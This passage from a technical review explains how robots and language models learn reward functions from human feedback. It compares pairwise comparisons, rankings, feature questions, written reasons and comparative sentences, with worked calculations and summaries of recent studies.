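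These results require the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, just as a linear reward needs a feature for everything the user cares about. The system must also be able to work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. If its estimates are off by up to δ, the bound grows by an amount proportional to δ in every round, and further feedback does not remove this loss.

The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis must receive the lowest penalty on average. Random comments fail completely and make the dimension infinite. Occasional misreadings are harmless if they don't favour a wrong hypothesis. A small bias is harmful, because an average verifier error of Δ adds a loss per round on the order of √Δ. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 can lower the reward by around 0.1 per round.

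The most serious problem for a robot is misreading feedback the same way every time. Suppose a user says "watch the pan" to mean "keep away from it", but the robot always takes this as a request to move closer. Each repetition counts as evidence against the true hypothesis until the robot discards it. One safeguard is to test a requirement before adopting it, as Li, Jiang and Li (2026) do in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*.

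A problem can have a large dimension and still be easy. If the feedback identifies the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX finishes in one step. Also, no one can calculate the dimension for a system that uses a language model as its verifier.

The practical version of HELiX asks a language model for three hypotheses and an action to match each, then has the model score every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested it on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it collected more reward than the same model using a single chain of reasoning but used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). They checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the candidates at 96% of steps. Both games have fixed rules and accurate feedback, so these results don't show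 how well HELiX would work with a person's changeable or vague remarks.

### Training language models on written critiques

Text feedback can also improve a system's behaviour without any attempt to infer what a person wants. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a language model in two turns. The model attempts a problem, receives a written critique and tries again. Users won't supply critiques once the model is deployed, so the training aims to improve its first attempts. Song and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) and try two versions.

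Self-distillation trains the model to produce its improved second attempt straight from the original question. Each second attempt gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Subtracting the average of the second attempts is more common, but it fails when critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts succeed and the model makes eight of them, there is a 66% chance that all eight get the same reward. Every weight is then zero and the model learns nothing. Subtracting the first-attempt average avoids this, because the weights reach zero only once the first attempts are as good as the second.

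Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn the reward. Its main advantage comes early in training, when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a model that learns only from rewards needs roughly a thousand attempts to get a usable signal, while feedback modelling can also use the critique that comes with each failed attempt.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques. One baseline learned from rewards alone using GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question. Another used GRPO over both turns, with the critique in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training.

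| Task | Before training | GRPO, reward only | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

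On two of the three puzzles, both methods more than doubled the accuracy of the baselines. On the third, Binary Matrix, two-turn GRPO had already reached 95%. In mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections, the gains were only a few percentage points. Another baseline, Feedback Descent, uses critiques to revise text without retraining the model. It stayed at 5.5% on Knights and Knaves but did well at story writing, scoring 8.25 out of 10 against 8.80 for self-distillation.

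Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse, so the content of the critiques helped, as well as the chance to try again. The critic was a far larger model than the learner, and the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from that. A person with no more expertise than the learner might help much less.

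RLTF does not learn a reward function from human sentences. Its rewards come from automatic checks of the answers or, for creative writing, from a language model judge, and no person wrote any of the critiques. Chen and colleagues' recommender has the same limitation. A simulated customer writes the reviews, and the reward depends on whether the system names the item the real customer chose next. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) extends the two-turn idea to simulated social behaviour, where feedback is noisier and more subjective, but it also trains behaviour directly. A household robot trained this way might behave better, but it would have no separate estimate of its user's preferences to apply to a new task.

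Still, these experiments show that how much a learner gains from a message can differ from how much information the message contains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems by self-distillation and changed only the form of the feedback. The model answered 30.6% of test questions correctly when the feedback was a full reference solution, and 35.8% when it was a critique that repeated the model's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward reached 19.7%.

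The critic worked from the model's attempt and the reference solution, so the solution already contained what was needed to find the mistake. The solution taught the model less than the critic's feedback did because its phrasing and method differed from the attempt throughout, which pushed the model to change even the steps it had got right. Xu and colleagues' table shows the opposite order, with a full demonstration beating a correction. The feedback's lead of five percentage points is weak evidence, though, because the test had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best result from several points in training.

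## Choosing between comparisons, rankings, sentences and mixtures

In the kitchen example, one sentence gave the robot slightly more information than two comparisons, but the comparisons may be quicker to answer. If the user has ten minutes to spare, the designer should care about how much the robot learns in that time and how much effort it takes the user.

### Information per second

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compare question formats by their information rate:

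information rate = expected information gain / expected cost of answering

They measure the burden on the person in seconds, although they could use any other kind of burden. In their main experiment, which uses words rather than robots, a system has to learn which words people find positive, such as "healthy", and which they find negative, such as "scary". It starts from each word's embedding, a list of 300 numbers that a neural network uses to represent the word's meaning, and looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups.

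In the simplest question, the person labels one word as positive or negative. In a selection, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and labels it. In a ranking, the person orders the whole list and marks where the positive words end. The table shows what it took to classify 75% of words correctly when the lists had four words and the system chose the words actively.

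| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 4.37 | 1,310 | 5,700 |
| Selection from four | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 3,000 |
| Ranking of four | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 3,300 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Rankings needed 85% fewer answers than labels, but each ranking took four times as long, so they saved only about 42% of the time. Selections saved about 47%, even though a selection can carry less than half as much information as a ranking.

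The ceiling for rankings in this table is higher than the published one. Four words have 4! = 24 possible orders, and the dividing line can go in five places, which makes 120 possible answers and log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give the right formula but print about 4.3 bits beside it, less than the 4.6 bits in the order alone. Their results fit the higher figure, since 191 rankings were as useful as 1,310 labels, or 6.9 labels each, though the match is partly luck because real answers fall short of the ceiling. The correction matters to a designer because it raises the most that rankings could provide from 0.25 bits per second, barely more than the 0.23 for labels, to 0.40, much closer to the 0.46 for selections.

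The gap between selections and rankings is too small to decide between them. In fact, when Martín-Urcelay and colleagues allow for noisy answers, their estimated information rates are higher for rankings at every list length. The best format by that measure is a ranking of ten words, and the best selection uses three. Choosing from ten words instead of three reduced the error faster per question but more slowly per second. When they changed the assumed response times, the best format became a selection from two words, so the choice of format depends on the interface.

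The times come from an online study of 101 people with lists of two to eight words. Each extra word added 0.6 seconds to a selection and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. The study did not time labels on their own. The 4.37 seconds for a label equals the average of the two fitted lines' predictions for a one-word list. Both that length and the recommended ten-word ranking are outside the tested range. The learning curves used answers from simulated people, whose judgments were equally noisy in every format. After attention checks, 83 participants remained for selections but only 63 for rankings, so real people may make more mistakes when they rank.

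Nobody in these experiments wrote a sentence, so they don't show where sentences would fall in the table.

### Watching takes time too

A person can read a word at a glance but has to watch a trajectory for the whole clip, which favours formats that need fewer clips. Suppose each clip in the kitchen lasts 5 seconds and choosing between two takes another 2 seconds. A mixed comparison at 90% accuracy then yields 0.53 bits in 12 seconds, or 0.044 bits per second. A sentence that yields 1.15 bits needs only one clip, so it yields more information per second than the comparison if the user spends less than 21 seconds thinking of it and saying it.

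With one-second clips, the user would have about 8 seconds to produce the sentence. With 5-second clips that play side by side, the limit would be about 10 seconds. Spoken feedback such as "move faster" easily fits within these limits, but a typed explanation may not.

Long clips are a bigger problem for rankings than for the other formats, because the person has to remember several clips, which don't stay on the screen as a list of words does. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes the format for robots, in which a person ranks three or more trajectories by preference. The usual response model, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three trajectories have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of getting the whole order right is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

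A ranking of four trajectories implies six pairwise comparisons but carries at most 4.6 bits of information, so the system should not count the six comparisons as independent answers. The same applies to the comparisons implied by the rule about the pan.

### Effort

Giving feedback takes mental effort as well as time. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that mental load and perceived usability differ significantly between ways of teaching a system, and these factors can affect the quality of what people teach. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as quick and easy, but says a robot needs more of them. User studies of robot feedback, covered later, record both response times and convenience ratings.

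Hard questions can also waste time by producing bad answers. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), a robot must work out which of several similar objects a person means. It considers how easy a question is to answer as well as how far it would narrow down the objects, because a wrong or uncertain answer leads to more questions.

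A designer can account for the effort of answering a question by giving the question a penalty. Bıyık and colleagues let each query have its own penalty and stop asking once the expected value of the next answer no longer exceeds that query's penalty. The robot can also choose the question format. *INQUIRE*, an algorithm from 2022, estimates the information gain of several types of question and picks both the type and the specific question. The designer can set a different penalty for each type.

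### Asking which feature mattered

Once a person has watched two trajectories, a second question about the same pair costs little. Basu and colleagues ask which trajectory the person prefers and then which feature was most responsible for the choice. With F features, the two answers together can carry up to 1 + log₂(F) bits, or 3.8 bits for the seven driving features in their experiments. Their response model for the second answer is

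P(names feature f | w) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|)

where β is the rationality coefficient. A person is most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the trajectories. The formula works if the designer defines every feature so that more of it is better. For someone who wants less of a feature, the weight would be negative and the model would predict that they hardly ever mention it, so a more general version should use the size of the weight.

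In the kitchen, asking "was it the speed or the distance?" after a mixed comparison shows which feature decided the choice. If the user is 90% accurate on that question too, the answer adds another 0.53 bits. With 5-second clips and 3 seconds for the extra answer, the rate rises from 0.044 to 0.071 bits per second.

Basu and colleagues tested feature questions on ten students with driving experience. Each student answered 20 comparisons alone and 20 with an added feature question, and the system learned a separate reward from each set. In new traffic situations, participants chose the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7. Both methods used the same number of comparisons, but the feature questions doubled the number of answers, so the study doesn't show how much better that method was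 per minute.

People sometimes cannot say which feature mattered. In simulations with one set of true weights, letting the user skip the feature question raised the final probability of those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the system also predicted skips and chose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues did not expect this drop and suspect their rule for selecting questions interacts badly with the model of skipping. Feature questions also fail if the features have no names a user would understand, which is common when a neural network learns them.

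### Asking for a reason in words

An open question lets people give feedback without seeing a list of features. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people write a reason after each comparison. GPT-4 reads the text and a list of features, then returns each feature the person mentioned, whether they approved of it, and whether its value was high or low. For example, it turned "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace" into approval of a large distance from people and a low speed.

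The system then searches the preferred trajectory for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest. It trains the reward model, a neural network, to score that stretch higher if the person approved and lower if they did not. A comparison alone applies to the whole trajectory, so the network must infer which moments led to the preference. Each feature is either absent from the reason or has one of four descriptions, so three features allow 5³ = 125 possible reasons. A choice plus a reason can therefore carry at most about 8 bits.

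On two simulated control tasks, the method learned faster from 200 questions than a method using ordinary comparisons did from 400. A program answered the questions with a 10% error rate and supplied the features directly instead of writing sentences. The features were forward speed for a running robot and distance to the target for a reaching arm. The true rewards consist mostly of these quantities, so the explanations were more informative than a person's would usually be.

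Holk and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which a simulated robot had to pass three people on its way to a goal. One group of 20 participants only made comparisons, and another group of 20 could also give reasons for their choices. With 400 comparisons from each group, the robot reached a reward of just above 0.8 with reasons and about 0.6 without. Holk and colleagues did not report how long the writing took. Participants who could give reasons wrote something 61% of the time when they had a preference, so a designer can't count on a reason for every choice.

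GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on the feature 86% of the time, on the approval 77% and on whether the value was high or low 80%. It invented a feature in about 12% of cases. This is worse than missing one, because the system then trains on a reason that nobody gave, whereas after a miss it still has the comparison. Many of the errors matched the prompt's description of the robot's goal, which suggests that GPT-4 sometimes filled in what a person would be expected to want.

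### Starting from an instruction

Language can also narrow the possibilities before the first comparison. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, describe a route planner whose user might ask for "routes that are safe and scenic". The system repeatedly asks a language model to turn the request into weights on concepts such as safety, scenery and speed. Because the model's output varies, this produces a cloud of plausible weights. The closer a set of weights is to the cloud, the higher its probability. Comparisons then update it:

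P(w | choices, language) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | language)

The first factor on the right is the Bradley–Terry model, and the second comes from the language model. Users can also explain their choices, and these explanations update the second factor.

In simulations, this worked better than comparisons alone, especially when there were few answers. The relative importance of the concepts was learned mostly from the language, and further comparisons barely changed it. The results depended on the language model, though. In a household task with five answers, the system predicted 92% of new preferences correctly with Mistral-7B, a small open model, against 82% for comparisons alone. With GPT-4o-mini it predicted 83% correctly, but its planned behaviour had nearly three times the excess cost of the comparison-only method, because the model got some instructions badly wrong.

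Mahmud and colleagues use a language model for a second job, which is to screen questions. The system sorts candidate pairs by uncertainty, and the language model goes down the list until it finds one that it expects the user to be able to answer. It bases this on the user's earlier comments about which questions were hard. Screening helps only if

share of answerable questions it accepts + share of unanswerable questions it rejects > 1

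A screener's score is the fraction of answerable questions it accepts plus the fraction of other questions it rejects, so a random screener would score 1 on average. Mistral-7B scored 0.95 on the routing task, so screening with it would have made things worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 72% of the answerable questions and rejected 62% of the others, for a score of 1.34.

Without screening, users could answer 43% of the questions that the system selected. If Gemini screened 100 such questions, it would accept 31 of the 43 answerable ones and 22 of the 57 unanswerable ones. Users should therefore be able to answer 31 of the 53 accepted questions, or 58%, which matches the simulation. On the household task, screening produced only two or three more answers in 30 questions and improved the results slightly.

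The system's own selection rule caused part of the problem. Users could answer 64% of random routing questions, so choosing by uncertainty made the questions harder. Unlike information gain, the rule does not discount questions the user would find hard to decide, so a system using information gain might need less screening. All the users were simulated, and a fixed rule decided which questions they could not answer.

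### Telling the person what to look at

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot supplies the language, whereas the user supplies it in the mixtures described so far. Before a comparison, the robot might explain that it is unsure about the distance to people and ask the user to focus on that. The user still only picks a trajectory, so each answer carries at most 1 bit, but more of that information concerns the feature the robot needs to learn about. In Xing's terms, the explanation is meant to raise the user's attention to that feature.

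The robot first learns from demonstrations, which makes sense because Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that collecting demonstrations before asking for comparisons maximises information gain. But people who demonstrate a task tend to neglect some features. Someone carrying a mug of coffee may keep it upright but pay little attention to how close it gets to another person. A robot that treated the demonstration as a full account of the person's preferences would infer that closeness doesn't matter, and would waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

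Merker and colleagues therefore sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations covered well, starts over on the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. They call the result an informed prior. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically targets them.

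The experiments simulated a robot arm carrying objects across a cluttered surface and measured the true reward of the trajectories the robot rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior beat standard active comparisons by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 combinations, so a designer should expect gains closer to the averages.

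In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. A user who looks only at the distance to people reveals nothing about how to trade it off against the other features. As the robot became more certain of that one weight, the other weights shrank relative to it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

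In a study with 12 people, the informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and together they helped more than their separate effects combined. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having explanations. Some liked knowing what to look for, while one "liked balancing" the features and another was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

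The study gave every participant the same goals and told the robot which feature was neglected, so it did not test personal preferences or whether the robot could identify the neglected feature itself. The method's response model also assumes that people follow the instruction and ignore everything else, so if a user rejects a trajectory because it passes too close to a laptop, the robot may attribute the choice to the distance from people.

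### Picking a format

For a new robot with short clips, pairwise comparisons are a sensible default because they need the least preparation. If the features have names that users understand, adding a feature question is probably the improvement that takes the least extra effort, since the user has already watched the pair. Comparative sentences are more attractive when the clips are long or users would rather speak than watch alternatives. An initial instruction is worth collecting if the developer has first checked that the language model interprets it reliably.

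In the table, the times for selections and rankings come from the word task, where people also gave labels, but the ceilings are for trajectories without labels.

| Format | Most bits per answer | Time | What the designer must build first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | Two clips and a click; 3–5 s if clips are short | Features or a reward network | The trajectories are too similar to tell apart |
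| Selection from four | 2 | Four clips; 6.5 s for words | A model of choices from a list | Longer lists take more time than they are worth |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 | Four clips; 17.3 s for words | A model of whole rankings | The person forgets clips or misorders close ones |
| Comparison and feature question | 2.6 with three features | Two clips and two clicks | Features that users can understand | The person doesn't know which feature mattered |
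| Comparison and written reason | About 8 with three features, as in Holk and colleagues | Two clips, a click and typing | A language model and measurable features | The language model invents a reason, or the person gives none |
| Comparative sentence | 2.6 with six meanings | One clip and the time to phrase it | A system that links sentences to trajectories | The system misreads the sentence |
| Instruction, then comparisons | Depends on the instruction; 1 per comparison | One message, then as for comparisons | Named concepts and a language model | The language model proposes the wrong weights |
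| Comparison with guidance from the robot | 1 | Two clips, a line to read and a click | A way to detect neglected features | The robot doesn't learn how to trade features off |

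## Learning a reward from sentences through a shared representation

A robot can learn from a pairwise comparison once it has a reward function to update, but to learn from a sentence such as "move farther from the pan", it must also relate the words to its own motion. Yang and colleagues train two neural networks, one for trajectories and one for sentences, to produce embeddings in the same space, where a sentence represents a direction in which a trajectory can move.

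### Describing a difference without judging it

Each training example consists of trajectory A, trajectory B and a sentence describing how B differs from A. If B is faster, the sentence might be "move faster". This description remains correct even if the user prefers the slower trajectory, so the robot can learn the language once, before it interacts with any user. A program can also produce these sentences by measuring which trajectory is faster.

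Yang and colleagues trained controllers on rewards with random weights to get varied behaviour in the two simulators. They recorded 448 trajectories of an arm lifting a cube in Robosuite and 324 of an arm pressing a button in Meta-World. They collected another 321 for the real kitchen. Even a small set of trajectories yields many pairs, because any two can be paired. The 359 Robosuite trajectories set aside for training provide 64,261 pairs.

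The test sets contain new trajectories and new sentences, but the sentences describe the same three to five features as the training sentences. Good test results therefore show that the system can handle new wording, but don't show whether it can handle new topics. Yang and colleagues note that their networks don't need hand-designed features as input, but in these experiments such features determined which differences the sentences mentioned, and so what the networks could learn to recognise.

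### Putting motion and words in one space

The trajectory network converts each state and action into an embedding. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version of the method, averaged these embeddings over the whole trajectory. An average suits features such as speed, but it can hide brief events. In a 500-step trajectory, one step next to the pan has a weight of only 1/500, so it barely changes the average unless the network gives that step an unusually large embedding.

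Write φA and φB for the embeddings of the two trajectories and ψ for the embedding of the sentence. Training minimises the alignment loss:

L_align = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φB − φA))

The dot product ψ · (φB − φA) multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is positive when the sentence embedding points in roughly the same direction as the change from A to B. The sigmoid turns this number into a probability, and the loss is small when the probability is high. Suppose "move faster" has the embedding (1, 0) and the change from A to B is (0.5, −0.1). The dot product is 0.5, the probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the sentence embedding pointed the opposite way, the loss would be 0.97, and training would turn the embeddings towards each other.

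This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the sentence in place of the reward weights. "Move faster" acts as a reward function that depends only on speed, and B should score higher than A under it. But the loss doesn't force the direction for speed to be independent of the others. If fast trajectories in the training data also tend to pass nearer the pan, the direction for "move faster" may partly encode "move nearer" too. Training controllers on many different reward weights should weaken such correlations.

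The networks could also reduce the loss by making every embedding longer, without improving any direction. A second loss discourages this:

L_norm = α × [max(‖φA‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φB‖ − 1, 0)] + β × (‖ψ‖ − 1)²

Here ‖φ‖ is the length of an embedding. The first part penalises trajectory embeddings longer than 1, and the second penalises sentence embeddings whose length differs from 1. (The published formula has ‖ψ − 1‖², but the accompanying text describes the version above.) Hirota and colleagues kept this design and set α to 1 and β to 0.1 in the simulators. If all the lengths stayed within these limits, the dot product could not exceed 2, so the model could not assign a description a probability above 88%.

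For the sentence network, Yang and colleagues start from T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, because a few hundred sentences are too few to learn English from. They first freeze T5 and train only the trajectory network, then train both together, which they call co-finetuning. This produced the test accuracies given earlier, 84.9% in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World. With T5 frozen throughout, the accuracies were 76.3% and 73.4%, so co-finetuning removed just over a third of the errors.

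A larger language model may not help much with sentences this simple. Tien and colleagues used three sizes of BERT, an older language model. The largest scored 0.871 on validation data and the smallest 0.861.

### Learning from what the user said and did not say

When a user watches a trajectory with embedding φ and responds with a sentence, the system adds the two embeddings:

φ̂ = φ + ψ

The result represents an imagined trajectory, like the one shown but changed as the user asked. The robot never performs it or works out the motions it would require. The reward function, a small neural network in this method, takes embeddings as input, so it can score imagined trajectories as easily as real ones.

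The explicit loss uses the Bradley–Terry model to say that the user prefers the imagined trajectory to the one shown:

L_explicit = −log P(φ̂ preferred to φ)

The implicit loss uses the user's choice of topic. The system draws k other sentences from its stored list and adds each one's embedding to φ, which gives k alternative trajectories φ̃. It then assumes that the user prefers φ̂ to each of them:

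L_implicit = −average of log P(φ̂ preferred to φ̃), over the k unsaid sentences

The full loss is L_explicit + δ × L_implicit, averaged over all the feedback so far. Yang and colleagues give the two parts equal weight, and Hirota and colleagues make δ adjustable.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a more general form of the idea behind the implicit loss. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person picks roughly the one with the highest reward. The person need not see the options listed, but the system needs a rule that turns each option into a trajectory, because rewards apply only to trajectories. For the implicit loss, the options are the sentences the user could have said, and the rule is to add ψ to φ.

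Some of the "unsaid" sentences will be paraphrases of what the user said, because the system excludes only the exact sentence. With six equally common meanings, as in Meta-World, this would happen in about one draw in six. These paraphrases do little harm if their embeddings are nearly identical, since comparing two almost identical trajectories barely changes the reward.

### One update by hand

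Suppose the embeddings in the kitchen example have two entries, one for speed and one for distance from the pan. (Real embeddings have more entries, and none has such a clear meaning.) The four possible sentences are "faster" (1, 0), "slower" (−1, 0), "farther" (0, 1) and "nearer" (0, −1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward be linear, with weights w = (1, 0) after earlier feedback, so the robot currently estimates that the user cares about speed and not about distance from the pan.

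The robot shows a trajectory with embedding (0.6, −0.3), which is fast and close to the pan. The user says "farther", so the imagined trajectory is (0.6, 0.7). Each comparison in the loss now pushes the weights by

(1 − P) × (embedding of the preferred trajectory − embedding of the other)

where P is the probability that the current reward function gives to the preference. The less expected the preference, the stronger the push.

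| The user prefers "farther" to | Difference in embeddings | P before the update | Push on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory shown | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |
| "Faster" | (−1, 1) | 0.27 | (−0.73, 0.73) |
| "Slower" | (1, 1) | 0.73 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| "Nearer" | (0, 2) | 0.50 | (0, 1.00) |

The first row is the explicit part. The other three are the implicit part, and their average is (−0.15, 0.67). With δ = 1 and a step size of 1, the new weights are

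(1, 0) + (0, 0.50) + (−0.15, 0.67) = (0.85, 1.17)

The loss falls from 1.47 to 0.53. The explicit part alone would have given weights of (1, 0.5), and the robot would still have estimated that the user cared more about speed. The implicit part reverses that order because the user could have said "faster" but didn't.

The position of the trajectory shown, (0.6, −0.3), had no effect on the result. With a linear reward, adding ψ to any trajectory's position changes the reward by w · ψ, so "farther" has the same effect whether the robot nearly touched the pan or stayed a metre away. A user who likes a moderate pace would say "faster" to a slow robot and "slower" to a fast one, and with a linear reward the two sentences would cancel out. The neural network can fit both by learning a reward that peaks at a pace in between.

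### Do both parts of the loss help?

Yang and colleagues trained the reward with each part of the loss alone and with both together, and Hirota and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds. In both simulators, the reward trained with both parts most closely predicted the simulated user's choices between test trajectories. The trajectory it ranked highest also had a higher true reward than the trajectories ranked highest by the rewards trained with only one part.

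The simulated users tend to mention the feature whose improvement would gain them the most reward. The implicit loss is based on a similar assumption, so the experiment gives it an advantage and provides little evidence about what happens when people choose their topics in some other way.

The match isn't exact, though, because the simulated users consider how much each feature could still improve, while the implicit loss compares steps of equal size. The implicit loss would therefore be wrong about the earlier user who usually mentioned the pan despite caring twice as much about each unit of speed. Even with such errors, the implicit part improved the results in these simulations.

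### Changing the trajectory without learning a reward

The shared space also supports a simpler method, iterative trajectory improvement. The robot shows a trajectory, hears a sentence and looks for another trajectory that differs from the first in the direction of the sentence. It shows that one next and repeats the process. Yang and colleagues search a fixed set of recorded trajectories and choose the one with the highest value of

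score(τ′) = ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ × ‖φ‖)

where φ belongs to the trajectory just shown and φ′ to the candidate. As described earlier, trajectories improved this way fell short of the best ones in simulation, because the robot forgot each sentence after using it.

The robot can get stuck. Suppose, for example, that it has three trajectories and the user values speed and distance equally.

| Trajectory | Embedding (speed, distance) | True reward |
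|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| B | (−0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |

The robot shows A, and the user says "farther". B scores 1.38 and C scores 1.05, so the robot shows B. The user then says "faster", and by symmetry the robot goes back to A. It can alternate between these two good trajectories forever without showing C, the best one. A reward learner trained on both sentences would give speed and distance equal weights and pick C.

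The published score makes this loop more likely. Yang and colleagues call it cosine similarity, but it doesn't divide by the length of the change, ‖φ′ − φ‖, so it doesn't penalise a candidate for changing things the user didn't mention. With that division, C would beat B by 0.89 to 0.71, and the robot would find the best trajectory after one sentence. It would still keep no record of earlier feedback.

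Tien and colleagues anticipated that following the latest sentence could sacrifice other features. They did not see this happen, which they suspected was because they had only 22 trajectories to choose from in the validation set.

Trajectory improvement still suits a user who wants one good motion now and doesn't need the robot to retain the preferences behind it. Searching a fixed set of trajectories limits what the user can ask for, but other systems avoid this. *OVITA* (2025) uses language models to adapt a trajectory and can create new waypoints, so it can follow a request to add a spiral halfway along the path. Its average success rate was 81.4%.

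### "A bit faster" and "much faster"

The norm loss pushes every sentence embedding towards the same length, so "a bit faster" and "much faster" move the imagined trajectory by about the same amount. The training data don't separate degrees of change either, since Yang and colleagues' list for Meta-World uses both "Move faster" and "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower" to describe the same change.

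This matters most when the trajectory is already nearly right. Suppose the user's ideal distance from the pan is 0.5 and the robot shows a trajectory at 0.3. The user says "a bit farther", and the system imagines a trajectory at 1.3. This misses the ideal by 0.8 instead of 0.2, yet the explicit loss trains the reward function to prefer it. If the trajectory is already perfect, any sentence trains the reward function to prefer a worse one, and the loss has no term for feedback such as "that was fine".

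A language model can estimate from a request's wording how large a change the person wants. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses one to convert requests into multipliers for speed, force and attraction to a place. "Faster" doubles the speed by default and "slower" halves it, while words such as "slightly" or "a lot" adjust the multiplier. The doubling is a convention, and different people may mean different amounts by the same word.

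Another solution is to use only the direction of the sentence. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, show the user two real trajectories and ask for a choice and a reason. They split each trajectory's embedding into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

part along the reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) × ψ

The part of the trajectory difference that lies along the reason's sentence embedding ψ doesn't depend on the length of ψ. The two trajectories determine how large the difference is. Training then makes the part along ψ account for the user's choice and keeps the rest of the difference from explaining it.

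Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour in a given task, so a reward function could fit the training choices by tracking colour instead of size. They then swapped the colours. After training on two tasks, a reward learned from choices alone predicted 60% of the preferences correctly when the robot had to pick up a cube, and the better of two versions that used reasons predicted 82%. Replacing the single reason, "cube is larger", with 16 paraphrases raised this to 87%. When only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, accuracy was still 78%.

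This method keeps T5 frozen and trains the trajectory network directly on the choices and reasons, without the separate set of descriptions that Yang and colleagues need. However, the user has to watch two trajectories and say more about them. The main cube experiment also used 1,000 simulated answers per task, far more than a person could comfortably give.

### Imagined trajectories that the robot cannot perform

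In the kitchen, the spoon hangs above the pan, so there may be no trajectory that picks up the spoon while staying well away from the pan. The system can still represent one by adding the representation of "farther" to that of a trajectory that picks up the spoon. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user can sincerely prefer something impossible, and that preference still shows what they value. The robot only has to choose a real trajectory at the end.

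The harder problem is that imagined embeddings often lie where there are no real ones. Training keeps trajectory embeddings to a length of about 1, and each sentence adds a step of about the same length. In the worked example, "faster" would have moved the trajectory to (1.6, −0.3), which has a length of 1.63. If the step has length exactly 1, the imagined trajectory stays within the limit only if

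φ · ψ ≤ −‖φ‖² / 2

In other words, the trajectory shown must already lean far enough in the opposite direction. If trajectories were spread evenly over a two-dimensional disc, 39% would meet this condition, and the share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The reward network therefore learns partly from points that no real trajectory occupies. The robot relies on this network to rank real trajectories, which it can do badly even if it fits the imagined comparisons well.

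A developer could shorten the step or replace each imagined trajectory with the nearest recorded one. But the recorded trajectory might differ from the imagined one in ways the user never mentioned, which is also why iterative improvement gets stuck.

### What people choose to mention

The implicit loss assumes that people ask for the most valuable change. Tien and colleagues wrote that the method would need a model of how people choose which feature to comment on. The rule used for the simulated users is only a plausible guess. People may instead mention what happened last, what is easiest to put into words, or what they think the robot can fix.

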